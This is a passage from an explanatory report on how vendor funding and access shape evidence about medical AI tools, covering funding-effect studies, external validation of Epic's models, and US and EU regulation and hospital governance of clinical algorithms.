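Developers of general models let researchers send hundreds of questions automatically through an API, a connection between programs, but makers of products for doctors usually don't. Oermann's group had to type in every question by hand, and ARISE at first tested only 100 questions this way. Some people can't use the products at all. Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian quoted in UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*, judges medical sources for a living but was locked out because she has no US provider number.

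Palmer says the main obstacle is the lack of API access and doesn't mention any terms of use that forbid testing. Companies can still attach conditions to access. Nadler says OpenEvidence will decide on access case by case and expects to be "very vocal" about how researchers run the test. The company won't support multiple-choice tests or ones whose answers some models have clearly memorised. Such advice can improve a study, but a company that can withdraw access also has power over researchers who ignore it. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing their plan and the company's comments before they start.

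Voluntary access also affects which products appear in the results. ARISE shared its early results with the companies before the larger test. Four companies provided API access, but UpToDate's Expert AI is missing from the paper. If companies that expect poor scores tend to stay out, the published figures will make products for doctors look safer than they are on average. Wolters Kluwer, UpToDate's owner, says it evaluates each request carefully and wants research that reflects real care.

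Nadler argues that patient outcomes matter more than tests of written answers. He suggests comparing readmissions, medical errors and deaths at hospitals that happened to adopt different tools. Oermann, on the other side of the debate, has a similar proposal. Such studies would need to account for other differences between the hospitals. They would also need funding, and the conflict of interest would return if it came from the vendors.

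Models also tend to go out of date before studies of patients are published. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and was published in June 2026, by which time OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with several newer models. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment. Tests of written answers are faster, but they can also fall behind. The NYU paper, published in June, covered GPT-5.2, and by July ARISE was testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

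Researchers can keep a test useful by running it again on each new version of a model. ARISE released sample cases rather than all its questions, along with its scoring rules and code, so that others could check the test with less risk of models learning the answers. Penda offers outsiders a working copy of AI Consult for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month, subject to an agreement. It has also published its full instructions to the model. A research group with no ties to Penda or OpenAI could use these to check whether a newer model gives safer advice.

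## Whether company involvement changes study results

OpenEvidence did well in the comparison it had asked for and badly in NYU's, but two studies can't show whether its involvement made the difference. Researchers have to compare many studies with and without company involvement to find out whether it changes results in general. They have done this for decades with drugs and medical devices, and have usually found a funding effect, meaning that sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. Far fewer such comparisons exist for medical AI.

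### The funding effect in drug and device research

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 company-sponsored ones would.

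The sponsored studies did about as well as others at assigning patients to groups and following them up, and better at blinding, which keeps patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. The reviewers concluded that the standard checklists for judging bias don't capture the cause of the funding effect. Reviews of medical AI have the same difficulty. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* covered mostly commercial products and had to consider company funding separately because its checklist didn't cover it.

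The Cochrane review rates the evidence that company funding biases drug studies as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions, although its senior author, Lisa Bero, called the findings "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). In surgery, five studies found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. In *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism in sample size*, 10 of 15 company trials had positive results, compared with 15 of 35 trials that researchers had started themselves. With so few trials, even a gap this wide could be due to chance.

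Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 trials, of which 409 had company funding. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92% of the 303 trials funded only by companies and in 80% of the 106 with mixed funding. COVID-19 trials account for about two of the 12 percentage points between these groups, because they were less likely to favour the sponsor and made up 23% of the mixed-funding group but only 8% of the company-only group.

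Both percentages probably overstate how often company trials succeed, because doctors tend to cite successful trials more. Companies also rarely pay for a large trial of a treatment that did badly in small ones, which is a legitimate reason for their trials to succeed often. Public funders may be more willing to test a doubtful treatment because patients are already using it. Siena and colleagues accept that their results don't necessarily prove bias. They also found that company-only trials were more likely than others to have their full protocols published (92% against 72%), although only one of the 303 had its data available.

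### How true data can favour a sponsor

A sponsor can get an accurate but favourable result by choosing a weak comparator, the alternative that a study tests the product against. Suppose that nurses without any software recognise 50 of 100 deteriorating patients in time. With a free score based on pulse, breathing and blood pressure they recognise 68, and with a vendor's model they recognise 70. A trial comparing the model with no software would find that nurses recognised 20 more patients in time, but a trial comparing it with the free score would find only two more.

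Siena and colleagues cite earlier research in which company-funded studies were more likely to use a placebo or a weak alternative as the comparator. Hopewell and colleagues suggest that readers consider authors' conflicts when judging whether a trial's comparator and patients were appropriately chosen. In the companion guidance on planning trials, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues ask researchers to explain their choice of comparator in the protocol and to state what authority the sponsor has over the design, analysis and reporting. Readers can then see who chose the comparator, but the explanation does not correct a poor choice.

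Selective publication can make a product look better without changing the results of any study. Suppose ten hospitals test the same model and get AUROCs of 0.61, 0.63, 0.65 and so on up to 0.79, with an average of 0.70. If journals publish only the five best results, the published average is 0.75. A company that pays for most studies of its product has more opportunity to publish selectively than a single hospital does. *Negative pressure wound therapy* reports that one manufacturer, KCI, sponsored about two-thirds of the randomised trials of a suction treatment for wounds. The paper raises concerns about unpublished results, but the data were too limited to show whether KCI's sponsorship had changed the evidence. University researchers also leave disappointing results unpublished, sometimes just because journals are less interested in them.

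The third mechanism is spin, the favourable wording of weak results. Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, looked for it in 423 medical AI studies from 2023. In 56% of the studies, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on statistically significant results. In 24%, the authors recommended the model for clinical practice without testing it on outside patients in the same study. Yuan and Tan also counted words such as "might" and "very" in 48% of abstracts as subtle exaggeration. This seems too strict, because "might" often signals caution.

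The researchers recorded each study's funding and competing interests, but their conference abstract doesn't compare spin in company and academic work. It therefore shows that spin is common in medical AI, without showing that companies cause it. Universities also spin results, as Lund University did with the MASAI trial's result for interval cancers.

### Epic's figures and the results at other hospitals

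The largest set of outside tests of one AI vendor's products concerns Epic. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients and compared the results with the figures Epic gives its customers. The researchers work mainly at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group.

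| Epic model | Outside studies | Average AUROC in outside studies | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, first version | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

For every model, the average AUROC in outside studies is below Epic's figure, by between 0.01 and 0.15. The Deterioration Index did almost exactly as well as Epic said it would. So did a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, which had an AUROC of 0.89 in its only outside study and 0.90 in Epic's tests. Epic had the same commercial interest in all these models, so that interest alone can't explain why the gaps differ in size.

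Patel and colleagues emphasise three models (sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care) whose confidence intervals they say don't overlap with Epic's. The evidence of a shortfall is weak for readmission, because the outside interval (0.68 to 0.73) and Epic's (0.73 to 0.74) meet when rounded to two decimal places.

The end-of-life model has a larger gap between Epic's result and the outside results, but two of the three outside studies included only people with cancer, who are harder to rank by risk than a mix of ill and healthy people. In the third study, of 215,731 people aged 65 or over, the AUROC was 0.82, which is still below Epic's 0.89, but the gap is about half as large.

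The sepsis average depends on which results the reviewers included. From Kamran and colleagues' study, they took the figure of 0.62, which is based only on scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria and so isn't comparable with a result based on every score.

Some researchers who tested Epic's models also had reasons to want them to do badly. At least three of the seven studies of the Deterioration Index came from researchers who were developing their own way to predict deterioration. One of these, led by Healcisio co-founder Shashikumar, found an AUROC of 0.72 for Epic's index. A rival developer's study can be sound, but the developer has a conflict of interest even if Epic didn't pay for the study.

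Epic replied that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. It said hospitals can adapt some of its current models to their own patients and pointed to the 2026 study of its newer sepsis model at four health systems. The reply is accurate, and Wong and colleagues found much better results for that model. But the reply doesn't explain why Epic's figures for the older models, which hospitals relied on when choosing them, were higher than other hospitals' results. As of August 2025, Patel and colleagues had found only one published outside study of any second version.

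### A children's sepsis model from another study

A model can still be useful after its accuracy falls. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an independent test at two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and the staff met briefly to decide what to do.

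The model predicted sepsis less accurately than its vendor had reported. Part of the difference may be due to the researchers' stricter test, which took account of the threshold and when the alerts reached staff.

The researchers then compared care before and after the hospital introduced the model. The average time to the first dose of fluids fell by about 17 minutes, a statistically significant change. The time to antibiotics fell from 112 minutes to 102, a change of borderline significance. Before the model was introduced, 45 of 741 children with sepsis (6.1%) died within 30 days, compared with 52 of 1,114 (4.7%) afterward, a difference that chance could explain.

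Even that difference may overstate the benefit. Staff identified sepsis in 0.28% of visits before the change and 0.34% after it, perhaps because the alerts helped them find milder cases. Deaths among children with sepsis fell only from 16.8 to 15.7 per 100,000 emergency visits. The result supports the claim that the alerts and team meetings sped up treatment, but it does not show whether they saved lives.

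### Bias or an ordinary fall in performance

Most prediction models do worse at new hospitals, whoever built them. During development, a model learns some chance patterns that don't recur elsewhere (overfitting). Other hospitals also have different patients and record their care differently, and treatments change over time. Patel and colleagues list these causes and note that they aren't unique to any vendor. They also list differences in alert thresholds, which don't affect the AUROC.

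The Deterioration Index's measured performance depends a lot on the hospital. In one study of seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. The vendor, software and research team were the same at all seven, so neither commercial bias nor a rival's bias can explain the range.

University models lose accuracy too, as TREWS did in prospective use. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* reviewed 235 models from 84 studies and found that performance varied widely between studies, most studies had a high risk of bias, and few models had been rigorously tested on external patient data.

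To isolate commercial bias, researchers would need to compare how much performance vendors' and universities' models lose at the same new hospitals. Suppose vendors' models average an AUROC of 0.85 in their developers' tests and 0.75 at the new hospitals, while university models average 0.83 and 0.75. Both groups fall by at least 0.08, so only the vendors' additional 0.02 could reflect commercial bias. Even that might have another cause, such as a greater difference between the vendors' original patients and the new ones. The Epic meta-analysis has no university models for comparison, so it can't separate these explanations.

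### Surveys of AI trials and radiology products

Most randomised trials of medical AI have had favourable results. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) found 86 such trials, of which 70 (81%) had a favourable result for their main outcome. An earlier review of 39 trials, described in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, found positive results in 77% and a low risk of bias in only 21%.

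Companies had developed the models in 47 of the 86 trials and universities in 35, with four of mixed or unstated origin. Han and colleagues didn't report the results separately for each group, and the total fits very different possibilities:

| Possible split of the 70 favourable results | Company models (47 trials) | All other models (39 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Large difference | 43 (91%) | 27 (69%) |
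| No real difference | 38 (81%) | 32 (82%) |

Even properly grouping studies by who developed the model wouldn't measure the effect of funding, because someone other than the developer may pay for the trial, as happened with MASAI.

Some of the 81% probably reflects selective publication. Han and colleagues cite a search that found 627 registered trials of AI technology, but readily identifiable published results for only nine. Many of the others may still have been running, but nobody knows how many had finished with disappointing results.

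The favourable results are also weaker evidence of benefit to patients than the percentage suggests, because more than half of the trials used a main outcome related to diagnosis, such as how many growths a doctor found. For example, AI helps doctors find more polyps during colonoscopy, but a review of 21 colonoscopy trials found no significant increase in detection of the advanced growths that matter most. Three companies, Wision AI, Medtronic and Fujifilm, ran 16 of the 37 gastroenterology trials, so their choice of outcomes has strongly influenced the evidence in that field. Wuhan University ran another eight.

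Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies of 173 radiology AI products approved for sale in Europe. They found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of the products in 2023, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Only about 24% of the papers went beyond technical performance and accuracy to examine whether a product changed doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs, a share that had hardly changed since 2020.

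Antonissen and colleagues also checked each paper's authors, funding and disclosures for ties to the vendor. They classed 49% of the earlier papers and 45% of the newer ones as independent, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of papers with ties is a reason to want more independent studies, but the researchers didn't test whether those papers reported better results.

Company money is also common in research on AI for family doctors. Of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, five had company funding and five declared at least one conflict of interest.

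### A direct comparison in fracture detection

One of the few direct comparisons of AI results by how the studies were funded concerns software that finds broken bones on X-rays. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 15 studies that had tested the software without a doctor's help.

| Funding | Studies | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
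|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4 | 94% (89% to 97%) | 86% (83% to 90%) |
| Other or none | 11 | 89% (82% to 94%) | 90% (87% to 93%) |

Specificity is the share of patients without a fracture whom the software correctly clears. The confidence intervals overlap, and Husarek and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

The software found a larger share of fractures in the company-funded studies, but it also raised more false alarms. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a fracture. At the rates in the company-funded studies, the software would find 188 of the fractures and raise 112 false alarms. At the rates in the other studies, it would find 178 and raise 80 false alarms. This difference looks more like the result of a lower threshold for flagging fractures than of a more accurate product. A lower threshold would still suit a company that advertised sensitivity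 and said little about false alarms.

How the studies checked for fractures may explain part of the gap. Two studies without company funding checked the software against CT scans, which can show fractures that are invisible on an X-ray, and found sensitivities of only 42% and 72%. The independent researchers may have happened to choose this harder test, which would make the comparison unfair to them. Or companies may avoid it because their products would look worse, which would make the choice of test part of a funding effect. Four company-funded studies are too few to show which explanation is right.

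Another result in the same review suggests that company funding made little difference. Doctors who used the software detected 15% more fractures, in relative terms, than those without it. The figure was the same when Husarek and colleagues left out company-funded research, but this is a weak test because it removed only one of six studies.

### Payments from the makers of AI devices

Device makers also pay the clinicians and hospitals that test, buy and use their products. In a *JAMA* study, David-Dan Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues found that makers of AI devices paid US clinicians and teaching hospitals $179 million between 2017 and 2023 (AuntMinnie, *AI industry paid $39.7M for radiology devices between 2017 and 2023*). About $59 million was for research and $120 million was for other purposes, including consulting fees, travel and meals. Heart devices accounted for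 $59.4 million and radiology devices for $39.7 million.

The total is about three times the $59.3 million that Bergman and colleagues counted for the same years, partly because it includes payments to hospitals. Non-research payments doubled, from $6.6 million in 2017 to $13.3 million in 2023. By then, the recipients included 14,066 physicians and 153 teaching hospitals.

These payments create conflicts of interest, but they aren't evidence that anyone's judgment changed. Suppose doctors who receive money from a device's maker use the device for 60% of suitable patients, while other doctors use it for 40%. The money may have influenced them, or the company may have hired doctors who were already its most enthusiastic users to train their colleagues. Research payments are especially hard to interpret because a hospital that runs a trial has to pay nurses and statisticians whatever the result.

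Timing would help to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could track doctors' use of a device before and after their first payment and compare it with use by similar doctors who were never paid. If both groups used the device equally often before the payments and only the paid doctors then used it more, influence would be the more likely explanation. Researchers would also need to check whether the extra use helped patients, since a doctor might have been slow to adopt a good product.

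The payment records are incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues could link payments to only 79 of the 846 devices on the FDA's list. Many makers of the other devices may have paid no one, but some radiology products are not covered by the reporting rules. A company that reports larger payments than its competitors may therefore just be disclosing more of what it pays.

### The missing comparisons

Evidence from drugs and devices makes a funding effect in medical AI plausible, especially where companies use the same methods, such as weak comparators. It can't show how large the effect is. Several comparisons would help:

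- the results of randomised AI trials, grouped by who paid for them and by the authors' financial ties
- tests of the same product on the same patients by its vendor and by independent researchers
- the loss of accuracy in vendors' and universities' models when both move to the same new hospitals
- the results of studies by researchers who own or license the model, compared with those by researchers who don't

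Some of this work would require little new data. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 54 randomised trials, tabulates each trial's comparator and main outcome and whether the result was positive. The table does not include funding, but other researchers could add it from the published papers. They would still have to account for differences between the products, because companies may choose to develop tools for easier tasks.

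Gensheimer and colleagues at Stanford compared Epic's end-of-life model with an academic one in people with metastatic cancer, but a comparison of one pair of models can't show how commercial and academic models differ in general.

Researchers would also have to look beyond funding to decide whether a study is independent. In *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions*, a test of stroke software at a specialist hospital centre, one author had co-founded the company Avicenna.AI and owned shares in it, and another had also owned shares. Researchers who checked only who paid for the study could have missed both interests.

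## Rules and hospital practices that could give clinicians control

Medical journals ask researchers to declare shares in a company whose product they test. Hospitals need similar information about the models they buy. Since January 2025, a US rule has required EHR companies to state who developed and funded their predictive models, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Hospitals will then depend more on device regulators, voluntary standards, and their own committees and contracts.

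### What vendors had to disclose under HTI-1

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary for companies, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so nearly all hospitals use it. In January 2024 ONC published a rule called HTI-1 that covered the predictive models, such as sepsis alerts, that come with certified software.

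Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog commentary, counts 31 facts that vendors had to make available to users. These included the model's developer, funder, purpose, training data, known risks, test results and monitoring plan. People in the field call these summaries model cards and often compare them to nutrition labels.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the developer and funding source among the facts that ONC required for clinical decision support before HTI-1. The new rule added descriptions of the training data, unsuitable uses, and any demographic or social data the model used. Vendors had to write the card in plain language but could put it behind a link. The regulation quoted in *Decision support interventions* (2024), a federal guide for vendors, also required the software to let designated users configure certain alerts.

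Model cards disclose awkward details that a vendor may be tempted to leave out when advertising a good AUROC. A card for the first version of Epic's sepsis model would have listed billing codes as the label and antibiotic orders as an input. An alert hospital committee could have suspected label leakage from those two facts, years before Michigan's researchers tested the model.

But vendors write the cards themselves, so even with a funding line, Practice Fusion could have left out the opioid company behind its pain alert. In a letter defending the cards, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a health AI company accused of making false claims to hospitals. Either a regulator needs to check the cards, or a buyer needs to test the model and be able to hold the vendor to what it wrote.

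### ONC's reasons for withdrawing the cards

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the model cards as part of a larger rule called HTI-5. Healthcare Dive reported that the proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification requirements and revised seven. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule as significantly scaled back, but it still abolishes the model cards and the vendors' duty to manage their models' risks.

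ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards. It said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened or edited one. California replied with findings from an inquiry it began in 2022. Many hospitals had told the state that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that vendors kept important information secret. Some had removed race from the data without checking whether this reduced or increased bias. The inquiry shows that hospitals needed information, but it began before the cards existed, and California's letter gives no example of a card that changed a hospital's decision.

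A better reply is that the cards were always meant mainly for hospitals' purchasing and safety teams, not bedside clinicians. Similarly, a nurse doesn't read the test report for an infusion pump, but someone in the hospital should read it before buying one. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed dropping the cards, and some made this point.

ONC also said that no published research showed the cards had improved hospitals' use of AI. Neither side's evidence contradicts this, but vendors had been producing cards for less than a year when ONC made its proposal. ONC could have first surveyed hospitals on whether a card had ever led them to reject a model or change a threshold.

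EHR companies complained that they had to produce model cards while competitors sold similar AI to the same hospitals without them. This is a real gap, since most hospitals with predictive AI use some models from other companies. Extending the requirement to those companies would also have closed the gap, but ONC's programme is voluntary, so that would probably have needed action by Congress or another agency.

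Finally, ONC argued that fewer requirements would encourage innovation. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion in total, or $108.1 million a year. The estimate covers every change in the rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost. It also counts developers' savings on compliance, though some of the work moves to hospitals. California points out that federal anti-discrimination law still requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability. Hospitals lose a source of the information they need to do this.

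Both sides have interests in the outcome. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system vendors, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, though its statement doesn't mention the cards. California's attorney general enforces consumer law and benefits from more documents to examine. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes that ONC also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, so better evidence for the cards might not have persuaded ONC to keep them.

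GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December, so the cards remain compulsory for a few more weeks. Vendors may continue to publish them afterwards, and those with good results have a reason to do so. A hospital can also ask every bidder for a card and draw conclusions about any that refuse.

### What the FDA reviews and what it exempts

ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA. The FDA has more power than ONC did, because it can keep a product off the market, whereas a model card only describes the product. FDA authorisation addresses a company's incentive to sell a product before testing it. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an earlier device. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually involves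 clinical trials.

Many decision-support tools never go through any of these reviews. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports or advises a health professional, not a patient
- it lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software

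In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption. The 2022 version treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. Under the new version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a vendor whose program reads a patient's record and suggests an antibiotic used to have to offer a list to avoid FDA review. The program can now name one drug if the alternatives would be inappropriate.

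A single clear answer saves the doctor time and may prevent mistakes when the software is right. But the vendor initially decides whether its own product qualifies, and it avoids the cost of a review if it decides that it does. The condition about reviewing the basis for the advice is also hard to apply to language models. In Omar and colleagues' experiment with drug advertisements, most of the models' explanations didn't mention the advertisement, so a doctor could read an explanation carefully and still not learn what had influenced the recommendation.

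The FDA may yet treat these models differently. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and possible benefits of generative AI in patient care and asked for comments, according to *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026).

### Who pays Europe's assessors

In the European Union, the manufacturer states what its software is for, and that purpose determines how strict the requirements are under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. An organisation called a notified body must assess such software before the manufacturer can sell it. National authorities appoint and supervise notified bodies, but most are private, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees.

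This gives the assessor a conflict of interest, because a reputation for strictness may drive customers away. The regulation forbids notified bodies from tying their assessors' pay to the results. A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and if it withdraws an application before the decision, the body must inform the others. These rules make it harder to switch bodies when an assessment seems to be going badly, but the manufacturer can still pick a lenient body at the start. The FDA also charges manufacturers fees, but a company that dislikes its decision can't apply to another US regulator instead.

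Europe could remove much of this conflict by having a public authority collect the fees and assign the assessor. Manufacturers could then no longer choose an assessor that knows their type of product or has a shorter queue, so some products might reach patients later.

European approval doesn't guarantee that clinicians can see the evidence for a product. Antonissen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed paper for about a third of the radiology AI products on sale in Europe. The regulation also lets hospitals make devices for their own patients without involving a notified body, if they document that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. They can't supply these devices to other organisations. This exemption makes clinician-led models affordable, but the hospital then judges both its own model and the commercial alternatives.

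### Comments on an FDA proposal

Companies can influence the rules as well as the products. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting the maker of an AI device submit a plan for future changes, such as retraining, with its first application. The maker could then carry out the planned changes without a new review each time. Congress wrote a version of this into law in 2022.

In *Industry ties and evidence in public comments on the FDA framework*, Smith, Abhari and colleagues (2020) looked for financial ties among those who commented on the 2019 proposal. They counted every submission from a company, or from an association with company members, as having ties. For academics and doctors, they searched websites, recent papers and, in some cases, the federal database of company payments.

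| Financial ties to industry | Comments | Cited scientific articles | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 79 (63%) | 16.5% | 4 pages |
| None found | 10 (8%) | 10% | 2.5 pages |
| Unclear | 36 (29%) | 8% | 1 page |

Companies, their associations and their employees sent 64 of the 79 comments with ties. The other 15 came from submitters such as academics and mixed associations, who did not disclose their ties. The true share of comments with ties is probably above 63%, because some of the unclear cases must have had them too. But the definition was so broad that a doctor who had accepted a meal from a drug company with no AI products could count as having a tie.

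The researchers didn't record whether commenters wanted stricter or looser rules, so the study can't show that industry pushed the FDA in any direction. In a University of Oxford statement quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxford team warns of industry influence on AI regulation* (2020), Smith said the researchers didn't have a good idea of the ties' impact. Neither the FDA nor ONC counts comments as votes, and ONC dropped model cards against the wishes of most commenters. Companies also know a lot about how software changes after release, and commenters with industry ties were at least as likely as the rest to cite research.

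The imbalance also exists outside AI. *EMA and FDA psychiatric drug trial guidelines* classed 76% of the comments on European guidelines for psychiatric drug trials as coming from industry and only 3% as independent. Companies pay staff to write such comments, while hospital doctors usually write them in their spare time.

Smith and colleagues recommend that the FDA ask commenters to declare their interests. That would cost almost nothing and would let officials see, for example, that a professor praising a proposal advises a device company. It wouldn't bring in more comments from people without such ties, so they also suggest that the FDA alert medical journals when it publishes a relevant proposal and that universities give staff credit for responding.

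### The Coalition for Health AI

With the federal cards going away, hospitals may turn to the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which publishes its own model card. Hospitals, universities and technology companies formed the group in 2021, and its members have included Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Microsoft and Google. According to the California Department of Justice, 36 health systems have used the card, including Kaiser Permanente. In a CHAI survey with more than 150 responses, about 90% rated transparency as important. People who join a group that promotes responsible AI would be expected to say this. Neither figure is evidence that the card improved how anyone chose a model.

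CHAI's most ambitious idea was a national network of testing laboratories. A vendor would send its model to a laboratory, perhaps at a large teaching hospital. The laboratory would test the model on patient records the vendor had never seen and report how well it worked for different groups of patients. A small hospital could read the report instead of running its own study. The network would address the conflict of interest that arises when vendors test their own products.

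The laboratories would have conflicts too. A teaching hospital might test a model that competes with one it licenses or has a financial stake in. If vendors paid for the tests and chose the laboratory, they could pick the most lenient one, as European manufacturers can with notified bodies. The 2024 *JAMA* article that proposed the network had authors with such interests, including Suchi Saria, the founder of Bayesian Health, and leaders of AI programmes at Mayo, Duke and Stanford. Officials from the FDA and ONC were co-authors.

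Critics, including Republican members of Congress, warned of regulatory capture, in which the organisations a regulator is supposed to control shape its rules for their own benefit. If the standard required every model to pass tests at five health systems, patients would gain from the extra evidence. But Google could easily afford the tests and a start-up with ten employees might not, so the rule would also protect Google from competition. An outsider couldn't tell from the standard alone whether it was meant to benefit patients or Google.

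CHAI replies that it isn't a regulator, that its standards are voluntary and that start-ups and patient groups can join. It also planned to make laboratories disclose their ties to the developers whose models they tested. That reply is fair as long as hospitals can ignore CHAI without penalty. But in September 2025, CHAI issued guidance on AI jointly with the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals. The guidance is voluntary, but if accreditors or insurers began to require it, vendors would effectively have to comply.

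Excluding companies would weaken the standards in other ways, because developers know which tests are practical and which a model could easily pass without being safe. CHAI could reduce the risk of capture by giving people with no stake in a developer a majority of votes on each standard and publishing who paid for its work. Teaching hospitals that sell or license models would have to count as developers under that voting rule.

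### Hospital committees

A hospital decides whether to switch a model on, so its committee may give clinicians more control than any of these outside bodies do. The committee should include doctors and nurses who will receive the alerts, someone who can check the statistics, and patients. Finance and IT managers can explain costs and technical limits, but clinicians lose control if managers can approve a model over their objections.

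An appointment model shows why patients belong on the committee. The California Department of Justice reports that the University of California San Francisco found bias in an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that clinics could book two people for the same slot. The algorithm led to more double-booking of poor and marginalised patients. Double-booking helps the hospital fill its slots, but the patients are worse off if both turn up. A patient on the committee might have suggested reminders or transport instead.

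One patient on a committee with a dozen professionals can easily be outvoted or feel unable to object. Hospitals could appoint at least two patients, pay them for their time and let them delay a decision until the committee has answered their questions in writing. This would slow some purchases, including useful ones.

Committee members should declare payments and shares, and anyone with a tie to a bidder should not vote on its product. The hospital can check clinicians' declarations against the federal payments database, but not administrators', because companies needn't report payments to them. A radiologist who advises a vendor may understand its software better than anyone else on the committee, so she can answer questions and then leave before the discussion and vote.

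Recusal works poorly when the hospital itself has the conflict, as Memorial Sloan Kettering did with Paige. If a hospital owns part of a vendor, every employee has some reason to want the product to succeed. The safest course is to ask another hospital to evaluate the model and to agree in advance to publish the result.

There is little evidence on whether such committees improve patients' health. They also take clinicians away from patients, and a small hospital may have nobody who can check a vendor's statistics. In June 2026 the health department reported that healthcare organisations wanted federal help with governing and evaluating AI (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

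### How many hospitals test their models

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they test them for accuracy. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* article, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Among the 65% that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Of all the hospitals surveyed, about 40% had tested for accuracy and 29% for bias.

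ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey gives higher figures. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated it after putting it into use. Practice may have improved, but the two analyses may also have counted evaluations differently. Both rely on hospitals' own reports, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a full study to a quick look at one model.

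Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems, or built their own models.

Testing models takes staff time. Jonathan Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that an audit of two end-of-life models at Stanford, one from Epic and one built in-house, took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. At the same rate, a hospital with 50 models would need about 2,900 hours, or one and a half people working full-time for a year. It would also have to repeat some of the work whenever a vendor updated a model.

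Small hospitals also have too few patients. Suppose a delirium model catches 80% of cases in each of these tests:

| Patients with delirium in the test | Caught | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 500 | 400 | 80% | 76% to 83% |

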